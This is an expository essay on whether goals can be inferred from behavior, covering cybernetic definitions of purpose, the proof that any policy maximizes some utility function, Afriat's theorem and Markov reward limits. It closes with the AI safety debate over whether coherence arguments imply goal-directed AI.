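# Triviality and underdetermination of goal ascription from behavior

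## What it means to ascribe a goal from behavior

To ascribe a goal from behavior is to infer from what a system does that it has a certain goal. People do this with one another, animals, firms and some machines, and it mostly works well. But the practice has two weaknesses, both of which can be made mathematically precise. If nothing limits what counts as a goal, then some goal fits any behavior. And even when behavior looks clearly directed at something, several different goals usually fit it equally well. People disagree about what follows from this. Some conclude that purpose is only an observer's interpretation. Others answer that an observer just needs some starting assumptions, or that a system's causes and history determine its goals.

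### One thermostat, several goals

Suppose a thermostat checks the temperature of a room once a minute, in whole degrees. It switches the heater on if its sensor reads below 20 and off if it reads 20 or above. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. If the room starts at 17 degrees, it warms to 20 and then alternates between 19 and 20. Most people would say that the thermostat keeps the room at or near 20 degrees.

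The switching rule is the thermostat's *policy*, a rule that specifies what a system does in every situation it could meet, including those that never arise. It covers a reading of 45 degrees even if the house never gets that hot. A *history* is the full sequence of situations and actions over a stretch of time, which here begins "17, on; 18, on; 19, on; 20, off". A winter's history contains no reading above 40, so it fits both this thermostat and a faulty one that would switch the heater back on above 40.

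To say that the thermostat has a goal, one needs some way of writing the goal down. A *utility function* gives each outcome or history a number, higher for what is preferred. One that suits the thermostat is

U(history) = −(|T₁ − 20| + |T₂ − 20| + … + |Tₙ − 20|),

where T₁, T₂ and so on are the room's temperatures minute by minute, so that every degree of error costs one point. A *reward function* gives a number to each single step, that is, to a situation, the action in it and the next situation. For the thermostat the reward could be −|T′ − 20|, with T′ the temperature at the next reading. The agent is then taken to maximize the discounted sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later minutes count for less. Under this reward no policy does better than the thermostat's. Below 20 degrees, switching on brings the room closer to the mark; above 20, switching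 off does; at exactly 20 the room must drift a degree one way or the other, and the two actions come out equal.

So "it keeps the room at 20 degrees" can mean something precise, namely that the policy maximizes this reward. But other ascriptions pass the same test. If the formula uses the sensor's temperature instead of the room's, every number stays the same in an ordinary house. Or the goal could be 22 degrees, with the thermostat pursuing it badly because its sensor reads two degrees too high. The room would again hover just under 20. This last ascription changes both the goal and the *planner*, the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A poor planner with one goal can produce the same policy as a good planner with another.

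Hardly anyone takes these rivals seriously in daily life, because people know what thermostats are for. They have a *prior*, an assumption they make before seeing the behavior about which goals or kinds of agent are more likely. This prior is sensible, but it comes from what people have learned from shops and heating engineers, not from the temperature record.

### The cybernetic definition and what it excludes

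Philosophers were discussing the thermostat well before anyone had the mathematics. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Ralph Barton Perry argued that a process doesn't have a purpose just because it tends toward some notable end. When a moving body slows down and comes to rest, its earlier motion no more happens for the sake of the moment of rest than for the sake of any moment before it. Rest is an equilibrium, a state that the system's own law of change leaves as it is. Perry sharply distinguished tending to an equilibrium from tending to maintain one, which requires a response that cancels the disturbance. A candle flame regains its shape after a gust of wind only because the gust has stopped, whereas a furnace with a thermostat offsets the cold. Perry thought it was partly a matter of convenience whether to call this purpose, and he preferred to keep the word for less automatic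 adjustments.

The question came back in the 1940s with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the war. The project failed, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led him to think of purposeful behavior as action that narrows the gap between an actual and an intended state. He developed this idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purposeful behavior as active behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. A goal here is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it.

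"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", but does not specify who interprets it or under what constraints. The paper concedes that the definition is vague, and even "operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept and denies that it applies to every machine. In its examples, a roulette wheel is designed precisely for purposelessness. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement is not directed toward any final condition. A gun may be used for a definite purpose, but it can just as readily be fired at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it performs. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, is intrinsically purposeful.

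These verdicts are sensible, but they don't follow from the definition. A clock can be interpreted as directed to a final condition, since it runs down and stops. The word "intrinsic" excludes the clock and the gun, but it does not appear in the definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues come closer to explaining it when they discuss negative feedback, in which an object's distance from a goal at each moment controls its behavior. They suggest that all purposeful behavior may require such feedback, though they almost immediately allow that some purposeful acts proceed without it, such as a snake's strike, which is over too quickly for correction. Feedback also helps explain why it is reasonable to ascribe a goal to something that fails to reach it. A machine that chases a moving light and corrects too strongly will swing wider and wider and miss, much as a patient with damage to the cerebellum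 spills a glass of water while lifting it to the mouth.

In the 1943 paper's account, feedback does not fix the goal. The error that controls the behavior is the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so identifying the error still requires someone to interpret a final state as the purpose.

Seven years later the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the definitions one by one. The 1943 paper had defined behavior as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and Taylor observed that a static object would then be behaving whenever other objects moved around it. This objection alone is minor, since a parked car supplies no energy and so fails the test for active behavior. His objection to "correlation" is more serious. The paper never defines the word, and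 Taylor took it in its ordinary sense of some mutual relationship between things. In that sense, a stone at the foot of a hill has reached a correlation with the ground, and any object that ends up anywhere has reached one with whatever is next to it. Taylor also doubted that one can pick out the goal of an inanimate object's behavior without tacitly bringing in human purposes. For example, a torpedo's run ends in contact with a hull, an explosion and noise, and people single out the ship as the goal because they know why navies use torpedoes.

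The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed these objections with a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener and a rejoinder by Taylor. The reply includes an example, reproduced in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behavior whether a human drives it or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. Their case for treating the two alike is hard to resist, since behavior that is good enough evidence of purpose in one case should count in the other. But the example does not help with Taylor's worry about picking out the goal, because the car's purpose is already given in the description.

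Rosenblueth and Wiener also widened their classification so that passive objects could behave purposefully. Their examples were a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. The definition still excludes a fair wheel, which has no final condition that it regularly reaches. But once the source of the energy no longer matters, nearly anything that reliably settles into a final condition is a candidate.

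In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Mark Bedau considers a marble in a bowl. It shows both of the behavioral signs by which theorists had hoped to recognize goals: it reaches the bottom from many starting points (plasticity), and it returns there after a push (persistence). So does a pendulum with some friction. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher who defended this behavioral approach, conceded that if all such systems counted as goal-directed, the concept would cover nearly every process and would be superfluous. The problem is even more serious if the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby was right that every system goes to equilibrium.

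Nagel's remedy was to require that independent variables govern the system, but Bedau shows that a pendulum can still meet this condition. If it hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the weather, two independent variables govern it. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't exclude every pendulum either, since a steel bob above a magnet has gravity and magnetism. Requiring that the forces also work in coordination excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep the water in a mammal's blood at about 90 percent, which was supposed to be a clear case of a goal.

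In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties and that he owed an account of his own, which he gave in terms of belief and desire. He used both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he never thought about the chair. This account excludes the marble, provided we already know that marbles have no desires. It also treats behavior as evidence of purpose rather than as its definition. As Taylor pointed out, agents need not watch themselves to find out what their goals are. But everyone else has to rely largely on what the agents do, so the thermostat's rival goals remain as much of a problem for them as before.

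Taylor was right on the narrow point that the 1943 definition, as it stands, excludes very little. The examples draw the distinction that the definition should have drawn, but they do track a real difference between a torpedo and a stone. Taylor's own account of negative feedback describes that difference without mentioning a goal. The effects of what an object does act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. Whether a system contains such a loop is an ordinary causal question, separate from the question of which state to call its goal.

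### Triviality, underdetermination and observer-relativity

People who argue about ascribing goals from behavior tend to conflate three claims. *Triviality* is the claim that every behavior fits some goal, so saying that a system has a goal rules out no behavior. *Underdetermination* is the claim that several different goals fit the same behavior equally well. *Observer-relativity* is the claim that a system has a purpose only relative to an observer's choices, and that no further fact about the system determines its purpose.

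Triviality and underdetermination can each hold without the other. Suppose the only possible goals are to hold the room at some fixed temperature and to hold the sensor at some fixed temperature. A heater that flickers at random fits none of these goals, so triviality is false, but the thermostat fits two, so there is still underdetermination. If instead the only possible goal for any system is to do exactly what it does, every behavior fits exactly one goal, so triviality is true and there is no underdetermination.

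Neither triviality nor underdetermination implies that goals are observer-relative. Every body has a temperature, so having one does not distinguish a stone from any other body, but the stone's temperature does not depend on who is looking. An argument from triviality to observer-relativity needs two more premises. The first is that having a goal consists only in behaving in a way that fits it. This would still only give each system a great many goals. The second is that an observer's choice determines which of them the system counts as having. Bedau describes theorists who, once the marble passes their test, are tempted to say that a system is directed to a goal only relative to a human interest in it. He objects that undiscovered organisms would then have no goals, and that caring where the marble ends up does not give the marble one. Whether or not these objections succeed, the theorists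 could look for a better test instead.

Underdetermination alone also doesn't show that there is no fact about which goal a system has. If two suspects wear the same make of shoe, a footprint can fit both even though only one of them may have been in the garden. The conclusion would follow if behavior exhausted the facts that could make one ascription true and its rival false. Someone who accepts that premise must give up the idea that the thermostat's goal is really the room's temperature rather than the sensor's. It is a further claim that the goal becomes one or the other when an observer chooses. Second-order cybernetics, a later movement that studied observers along with the systems they observe, was willing to make that claim.

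### Four bodies of evidence

"The same behavior" is ambiguous, and what an observer can infer from behavior depends on what the term includes. At minimum, it includes one observed history. If a thermostat's winter log contains no temperatures above 40 degrees, an observer can't use it to distinguish a working thermostat from one that misfires above 40, let alone determine what either is for.

The whole policy provides more evidence because it includes what the thermostat would do at 45 degrees, and what it would do with a candle under the sensor and the room near freezing. In the candle case it would leave the heater off. That favors the sensor's temperature as the goal, although someone who thinks the goal is the room's temperature can still say that the candle misleads the device. Rosenblueth and colleagues use this kind of evidence in their argument about the gun. One shot that hits the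 target doesn't prove that the gun has a goal, because the gun would have fired as readily in any other direction.

A third kind of evidence is the policy a system would have in other environments. If the thermostat were wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would still close the circuit whenever it read below 20, so it would keep cooling a cold room. Residents who wanted 20 degrees would notice and reverse the rule. The thermostat's policy stays the same, which counts against both the goal of keeping the room at 20 and the goal of keeping the sensor at 20, since both temperatures now move away from 20. It doesn't count against "close the circuit when it is cold", but few people would call that a goal.

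Finally, there are the system's inner workings, which the 1943 paper assigned to a separate, "functional" method of study and meant to do without. But it relied on them when it argued that a frog's strike at a fly runs without feedback because nerve impulses would hardly have time to travel from the retina to the muscles. Some rival ascriptions differ only in what they imply about these inner workings. A thermostat set to 22 degrees with a sensor that always reads two degrees high behaves the same as an accurate one set to 20 in every situation, and only someone who opens the case can tell them apart. They would find a stored number, 22, but whether that amounts to a goal of 22 degrees depends on what the number does in the device, or perhaps on how it got there.

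## Why any behavior maximizes some utility function

Triviality has a proof only a few lines long. Take any system and the policy it follows. To keep things general, let the policy depend on everything that has happened so far, so that a thermostat could treat 19 degrees one way on Monday and another way on Tuesday. Now build a utility function by copying the policy. A history gets 1 if the system does what its policy specifies at every step, and 0 if it departs from the policy anywhere. In symbols, for a policy π and a history h of situations s and actions a,

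U(h) = 1 if aₜ = π(s₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, sₜ) at every step t, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π can only produce histories with utility 1. Chance may determine which situations come up, but it can't make the system depart from π. The system's expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities, is therefore 1. No other policy can do better, because no history has utility greater than 1. So π maximizes expected utility, whatever π is. The proof applies equally to a thermostat and to a heater that turns on and off on a pointless schedule.

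The construction also works for a system that acts at random if a history gets utility 1 when the system had some chance of taking each action in it, and 0 otherwise. The random system then gets 1 for certain, but it can't be the only policy that does, because the expected utility of a random choice is an average over its possible choices, and an average is never higher than the highest value in it.

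### Two steps, two actions and a twitching creature

Suppose a system moves twice, each time left (L) or right (R), and nothing else happens. Its policy is to go left first and then do the opposite of its first move. The table gives U for each of the four possible histories, along with a variant, V, which counts the steps that agree with the policy.

| History | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| L, L | 0 | 1 |
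| L, R | 1 | 2 |
| R, L | 0 | 1 |
| R, R | 0 | 0 |

The system produces L, R and gets the maximum either way. A policy here consists of a first move, a reply to L and a reply to R, so there are eight policies. The two that get the maximum both go left and then right. They differ only in what they would do after a first move to the right, which neither makes. But under V, if an accident pushed the system to the right at the start, going left next would still earn a point. A utility function can therefore fit even the parts of a policy that are never used.

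V needs more care than U if an action can end the history early. Suppose the policy is to switch off at once. Under V, a system could lose one point by staying on and then gain many more by following the policy afterwards. This wouldn't help under U, because a single departure from the policy forfeits all the utility.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, applies the construction to a creature called Alex that only twitches sporadically on the ground. If Alex can twitch or lie still once a second, a single minute allows 2⁶⁰ sequences, more than a quintillion, and U gives 1 to the sequence that actually occurs. On this reading, Alex cares only about making the right twitch at each point in the history of the world, whatever the consequences. Grace adds that Alex could instead care about outcomes and happen to want the exact course of events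 that includes these twitches, or could be indifferent between all outcomes. Because the same twitching fits all of these preferences, ascribing a goal to Alex is underdetermined as well as trivial.

All of these goals differ from the goal of twitching a lot. A robot that maximized its twitching would have a reason to protect its power supply, but Alex has none. If Alex breaks down and lies still, lying still maximizes U, because that is what Alex does in that situation. U is odd as a goal because nothing Alex could do would count as failing at it, whereas people say that a thermostat with a stuck switch has failed to keep the room warm.

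### Holdings and histories

The proof depends on letting utility range over whole histories. Otherwise, some behavior maximizes no utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes a trader that prefers a quince to an apple, a pear to a quince, and an apple to a pear. It starts with an apple, pays a cent to swap it for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third cent to swap the pear for an apple.

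The trader now has the apple it started with and three cents less. If it had refused every swap, it would have the apple and the three cents. Any utility function over final holdings that counts extra money as better ranks this second result higher, so the trader maximizes no such function. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. But the trader does maximize a utility function over histories that assigns 1 to the history containing all three swaps and 0 to the rest.

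That is probably a trick in the case of the fruit, but in other cases it is the natural description. Grace points out that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up in the same place, but no one thinks the airline has exploited them, because they wanted the trip.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, describes a similar case in which an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If utility is assigned to states of the world at single moments, and the agent could have stayed put, the $150 is evidence of incoherence. But the agent may prefer making the round trip, which counts as coherent if utility is assigned to the whole course of events. Ngo notes that no theorem requires the narrower reading, and that it would exclude some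 ordinary goals. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world at any one moment need not contain enough information to determine whether they have succeeded.

Restricting utility to states may not be much of a restriction. The traveler who returns to San Francisco is older and has new memories, so strictly speaking the traveler is in a different state and has not gone in a circle. If a state includes a full record of how the agent reached it, a utility function over states is equivalent to one over histories. An observer therefore has to decide which differences between states to ignore before calling the traveler's preferences inconsistent.

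### Broome on describing outcomes

The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) when discussing the requirement that preferences be transitive, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) retells his example of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he picks mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly.

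These preferences go in a circle, yet they seem reasonable. The usual remedy is to describe the outcomes more finely. Staying at home after turning down Rome then differs from staying at home after turning down the mountains, because only the second involves cowardice. The circle disappears because Maurice ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then the mountains, then home with cowardice.

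But this remedy removes any cycle of preferences, whatever the options are. Take an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The agent now ranks "A when the alternative is B" first, then B, then C, and "A when the alternative is C" last, so the cycle is gone. Broome concluded that transitivity is an empty requirement unless there is some limit on how finely one may describe outcomes. The utility function U relies on the same freedom, since it distinguishes histories by whether the system behaves in them as it actually does.

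Broome proposes to limit such distinctions by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Another version allows any distinctions but requires indifference between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Cowardice could be a good enough reason for Maurice to distinguish between outcomes. It is harder to find one for Filipović's investor, Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he dislikes certain shares when they appear next to certain others.

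An observer who uses this limit must have a view about what it is reasonable to care about before judging whether someone's choices are consistent. Broome readily accepted this, because his argument was aimed at followers of Hume who hold that no preference is irrational by itself and that rationality demands only consistency. Filipović doubts that the limit works. Suppose Maurice avoids staying at home only because he would feel silly turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them. To decide whether feeling silly is a good enough reason, one has to know whether it makes staying at home worse, which was the point in dispute.

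Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes and rejects a more permissive test proposed by James Dreier. Under this test, Maurice may draw the distinction if he cares about it and would, for example, prefer staying-at-home-having-turned-down-Rome to mountaineering. Mamou replies that someone could have the same circular preferences for an equally good reason and fail the test, such as a person whom Rome makes homesick only when home was the alternative. Another drawback, for anyone inferring goals from behavior, is that nobody can ever face Dreier's choice, since a person choosing between home and the mountains is not turning down Rome. One could ask Maurice about this preference but could not observe it in his choices.

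Mamou thinks decision theory assumes a description that already contains everything relevant to the agent. That seems right, but the observer still has to find such a description. An observer can make progress without a general theory of reasonable concerns by fixing some description of the outcomes before looking at the choices, and then keeping to it. Filipović reaches a similar position, proposing to give up the finer descriptions and treat requirements like transitivity as norms for particular domains.

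### Shoppers

Economists who study shoppers have long worked this way. They treat bundles of goods as the outcomes and assume that more is better. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved exactly when a record of purchases fits these assumptions.

Suppose an observer knows the prices and the bundle bought on each of several shopping trips. If the shopper bought x when y cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for x over y, which is strict if y cost less. A utility function fits the purchases if each bundle bought has the highest utility of all the bundles the shopper could afford with the money spent. By Afriat's theorem, some increasing utility function fits all the purchases if and only if the revealed preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

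A shopper faces prices of 1 and 2 for two goods and spends 4 on the bundle (0, 2), none of the first good and two of the second. The bundle (2, 0) would have cost 2, so the shopper strictly prefers (0, 2) to (2, 0). On another trip, the prices are 2 and 1, and the shopper spends 4 on (2, 0). This time (0, 2) would have cost 2, so the shopper strictly prefers (2, 0) to (0, 2). No increasing utility function over bundles fits both choices.

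Afriat's theorem also has a form that a computer can check. The purchases fit an increasing utility function exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every trip, such that

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of trips s and t.

pₜ stands for the prices on trip t, xₜ for the bundle bought, uₜ for its utility and λₜ for the value of an extra unit of money. On each of the two trips above, the bundle the shopper passed up cost 2 less than the one they bought, so the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

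If the shopper had bought (0, 4) on the second trip, there would be no contradiction. Let x and y be the amounts of the two goods. Then the utility functions x + 3y and x + 10y both fit the two purchases. But at prices of 1 and 5, a shopper maximizing x + 3y would buy only the first good, while one maximizing x + 10y would buy only the second. So Afriat's assumptions are strong enough to rule out triviality, but they leave plenty of underdetermination.

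They are also easy to undo. Without the assumption that more is better, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits any purchases. And if (2, 0) counts as a different outcome when the first good is cheap than when it is expensive, Broome's recipe removes the contradiction.

### Rewards that ignore the past

A reward function scores single steps, so it is narrower than a utility function over histories. It is *Markov*, meaning that a step's score does not depend on how the system got there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* which tasks such a reward can capture. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward captures it by making all the acceptable policies equally good and every other policy worse.

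They proved that some tasks have no such reward. Their simplest case is a world with two actions and two situations, both of which the agent will visit. The task is to take each action in exactly one situation, so the acceptable policies are action 1 in the first situation and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. Suppose a reward makes both policies optimal. Then either action is optimal in each situation. Since the reward doesn't depend on the past, taking the same action in both situations is also optimal, which the task rules out.

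"Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for the same reason. If always going left, always going right, always going up and always going down are all optimal from every square, so is every zigzag. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives the exact condition. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each situation such that the set consists of exactly the policies that keep to the lists. The "if" direction is simple to prove, because a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for the rest makes exactly those policies optimal.

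Every behavior maximizes some Markov reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Any deterministic policy that depends only on the present situation also meets the condition, with one permitted action per list. But a Markov reward can't make certain kinds of behavior *strictly* best. If an agent alternates between left and right in the same situation, any Markov reward that makes this optimal must make some policy that ignores history equally good, whereas the history-based U can make the alternation strictly best.

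Tasks of this kind are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random tasks for each of many small worlds, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly all cases, Markov rewards could capture only some of the tasks, and the share they captured fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. These limits also depend on the exact restriction placed on rewards. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed that if the reward for each step can be several numbers instead of one, any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies can be characterized by some reward.

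### The debate about coherence arguments

The utility construction became controversial because of an argument about advanced AI. *Coherence arguments* start from losses like the fruit trader's and conclude that an agent should maximize expected utility, because otherwise it would give up things it values for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is an influential version. As Grace reconstructs the wider argument, a very capable AI will tend to avoid choices that are plainly worse by its own standards, so it will roughly maximize expected utility, which is pretty much the same as pursuing a goal. Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, finds it surprising that we could learn anything about the behavior of future systems from such a simple argument.

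The usual mathematical basis for treating behavior as utility maximization is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It covers an agent who can compare any two gambles and whose preferences are transitive, change smoothly with the probabilities, and stay the same when both gambles are mixed with a common third. Such an agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that people misuse results like this one, which do not establish that an agent who fails to maximize expected utility will pursue a strategy when a plainly better one is available.

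Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to a different step, the inference from maximizing expected utility to being goal-directed. Everything maximizes the expected value of some utility function, even a twitching robot, which isn't directed at a goal in any ordinary sense. So even if a capable AI must maximize expected utility, it doesn't follow that the AI is goal-directed. Shah accepted that capable AI systems might well have goals, and even that people were likely to build them that way, but the reasons would have to come from facts about how people build AI rather than from the theorems.

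One of Grace's two replies is that an argument can be useful without ruling anything out completely. If pressure toward coherence makes some behavior more likely, knowing about it helps us predict behavior, even though every sequence of actions remains possible. This is correct, but it requires an explanation of where the pressure comes from.

Grace's other reply is that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, and not only on what it does. Imagine an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a dollar off in return for evening use only. It now pays a dollar more than at the start, and the user can't go to the morning classes. An observer could find a utility function that fits this behavior, such as one that values agreeing to offers. But suppose the program has internal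 preferences for gym access and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards. If it can notice this and change itself, it has a reason to do so, and its later behavior will be different.

Grace compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are enjoying each other's company. In the other, one person wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are standing still, but for different reasons, and the second will probably drive off eventually.

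In the comments on Grace's essay, Ngo objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have coherent internal preferences. Grace had suggested in a footnote that an internal feature counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This again defines preferences by behavior, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of characters in a video game. Health points are related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong.

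Ngo has found a real gap in the argument. The example of the parked cars is persuasive because the cars contain people, and nobody doubts that people have preferences. It is unclear whether anything inside Alex plays the same part. Still, the example shows that two systems can behave alike for now and later differ in ways that matter. That is enough for Grace to answer the claim that outward behavior settles whether a system is coherent.

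In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but proposes to call a system goal-directed only if treating it as a maximizer is the best or shortest way to predict it. Nobody can use the utility function U to predict the twitching robot, because writing U down requires already knowing what the robot will do. Shah replied that this makes goals depend on the observer's ignorance. Many people without technical training predict their laptop best by supposing that it has goals, but that gives them no reason to worry that it will take over the world. This objection works against a definition based on the best way for a particular observer to predict the system, but less well against one based on the shortest way, which brings in simplicity as a prior.

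Shah and Grace nearly agreed in the end. They distinguished having goals weakly, or being drawn toward something at least some of the time, from having them strongly, or pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Both thought that pressure toward coherence could move a system from weak goals to strong ones, though neither claimed to know how strong this pressure is. Shah objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. According to AI Impacts, pressure from within the system requires that the system can detect its inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it to matter, responds by becoming more consistent, and can change its own preferences.

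More recent work has mostly looked for the missing step outside the theorems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates goal-directedness from expected utility maximization and ties it to having preferences about the world. A program that learns to classify data as accurately as it can has no goal in this sense, but one that artificially counts one class twice has a preference. Expected utility alone can't distinguish the two programs, since each maximizes a utility function defined to match its own policy.

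*Math for AI safety* (2026) argues that competition may over time favor agents that look like maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way, because agents that pay to go round in circles end up poorer. Yudkowsky made a similar reply to Shah in 2026: training that grades an AI on later outcomes will penalize going round in circles, and will remove the strange preferences over histories that could make such behavior count as coherent. This argument is better than the one from coherence alone, but it depends on what the training rewards. A contest that awarded points for going round in circles would favor agents that did so, and they would be no less coherent. *Math for AI safety* also cautions that exact maximization over all possible histories would take an unrealistic amount of computation, so competition can at most produce agents that approximate it.

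### Which counterfactual choices matter

A critic argued that observers can often find out what a system would do in circumstances that haven't arisen. Shah conceded that expected utility maximization is not vacuous if one has such counterfactual behavior. This concession is puzzling at first, because the construction starts from a complete policy, which already covers every situation the system could meet. In the two-step world, V fit even the system's response to a mistake it never makes.

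The counterfactual choices that matter are ones in which the same outcomes appear among different options. Afriat's shopper needed two trips, with both bundles available each time, to contradict an increasing utility function. Choices can also contradict a utility function over whole histories. Suppose an agent could choose between complete histories, two at a time, and picked X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Then no utility function over X, Y and Z would fit the strict preferences behind these choices. A utility function could fit them only if the offer itself counted as part of the outcome, which is Broome's recipe again.

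In practice, no one can give an agent a complete history as an outcome, so utility has to be defined over smaller outcomes. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth (2024) uses a world in which the present state and action determine the next state, and considers values that depend only on the state at some final time. Suppose final states X and Y can both be reached from each of two earlier states, and the policy leads to X from one and to Y from the other. A utility function over final states that makes both choices optimal must rank X and Y equally, because each has to rank at least as high as the other. The policy therefore doesn't fit a goal of preferring X to Y or Y to X. A single run might pass through only one of the two earlier states, in which case it would not reveal the conflict.

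Suppose a device always warms a room from 17 degrees to 25 by the end of an hour and always cools one from 25 degrees to 17, though it could have ended the hour at the starting temperature in either case. Someone who sees only the first room would think that the device prefers 25 degrees to 17, and someone who sees only the second would think the reverse. Someone who sees both can reject both ascriptions if the goal concerns only the final temperature. But if the goal may also depend on the starting temperature, "move the room to the other temperature" fits both cases.

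## Ashby's argument that every system goes to equilibrium

The utility construction assigns a goal to any behavior by scoring histories. Ashby came close to the same result by asking where systems end up when left alone. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) treats goal-seeking as an example of behavior that is stable around an equilibrium. In a 1962 paper, Ashby argued that every determinate system, meaning one whose present state determines its next state, goes to equilibrium. Together these claims seem to imply that every determinate system is a goal-seeker.

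The inference is invalid as it stands. Even if all goal-seeking is stable behavior, some stable behavior may have nothing to do with goals, and two of Ashby's own examples seem to be of this kind. In one, lit petrol stays lit, and the flames grow back if they are partly put out. Ashby remarks that a fireman would find this stability highly undesirable.

His other example is causalgia, a severe pain in a nerve that an injury has partly cut. Impulses leak at the injury from the outgoing motor fibers to the incoming sensory ones, pass through the spinal cord and return to the injury. The circuit is stable when it carries few impulses or as many as it can, but not in between. Ashby used these examples to show that stability can be bad. They also count against reading a goal into every stable state, since hardly anyone would say that the nerve aims at pain.

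### Eight states

Ashby's book includes a system with eight states and the following law of change. The bottom row, added here, gives the number of steps from each state to the cycle where the system ends up.

| State | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | c | h | b | h | a | c | c | g |
| Steps to the cycle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

From a, the system goes through c, b, h and g in turn, then returns to c and repeats this cycle forever. Every other starting point leads into the same cycle. None of the eight states is an equilibrium in the strict sense, because none is its own successor. Ashby therefore extends the idea of equilibrium to a stable set, a set of states that the system cannot leave under its law.

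With that extension, his claim is true of every determinate system that has finitely many states and stays within them. Such a system must eventually revisit a state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. An equilibrium is a cycle of length one. The number of steps to the cycle falls by one with each move until it reaches zero, so we can say that the system's goal is to minimize this number. But the goal "stay out of d, e and f" fits equally well, since no state leads to any of those three.

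### Selection

In a passage from *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, Ashby starts from the premise that systems in general go to equilibrium. He adds that most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system going to equilibrium passes from a larger number of states to a smaller one. It rejects some states by leaving them and retains others by staying in them, which Ashby calls selection in a purely objective sense. He therefore rejected the common saying that a machine cannot select, writing that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection".

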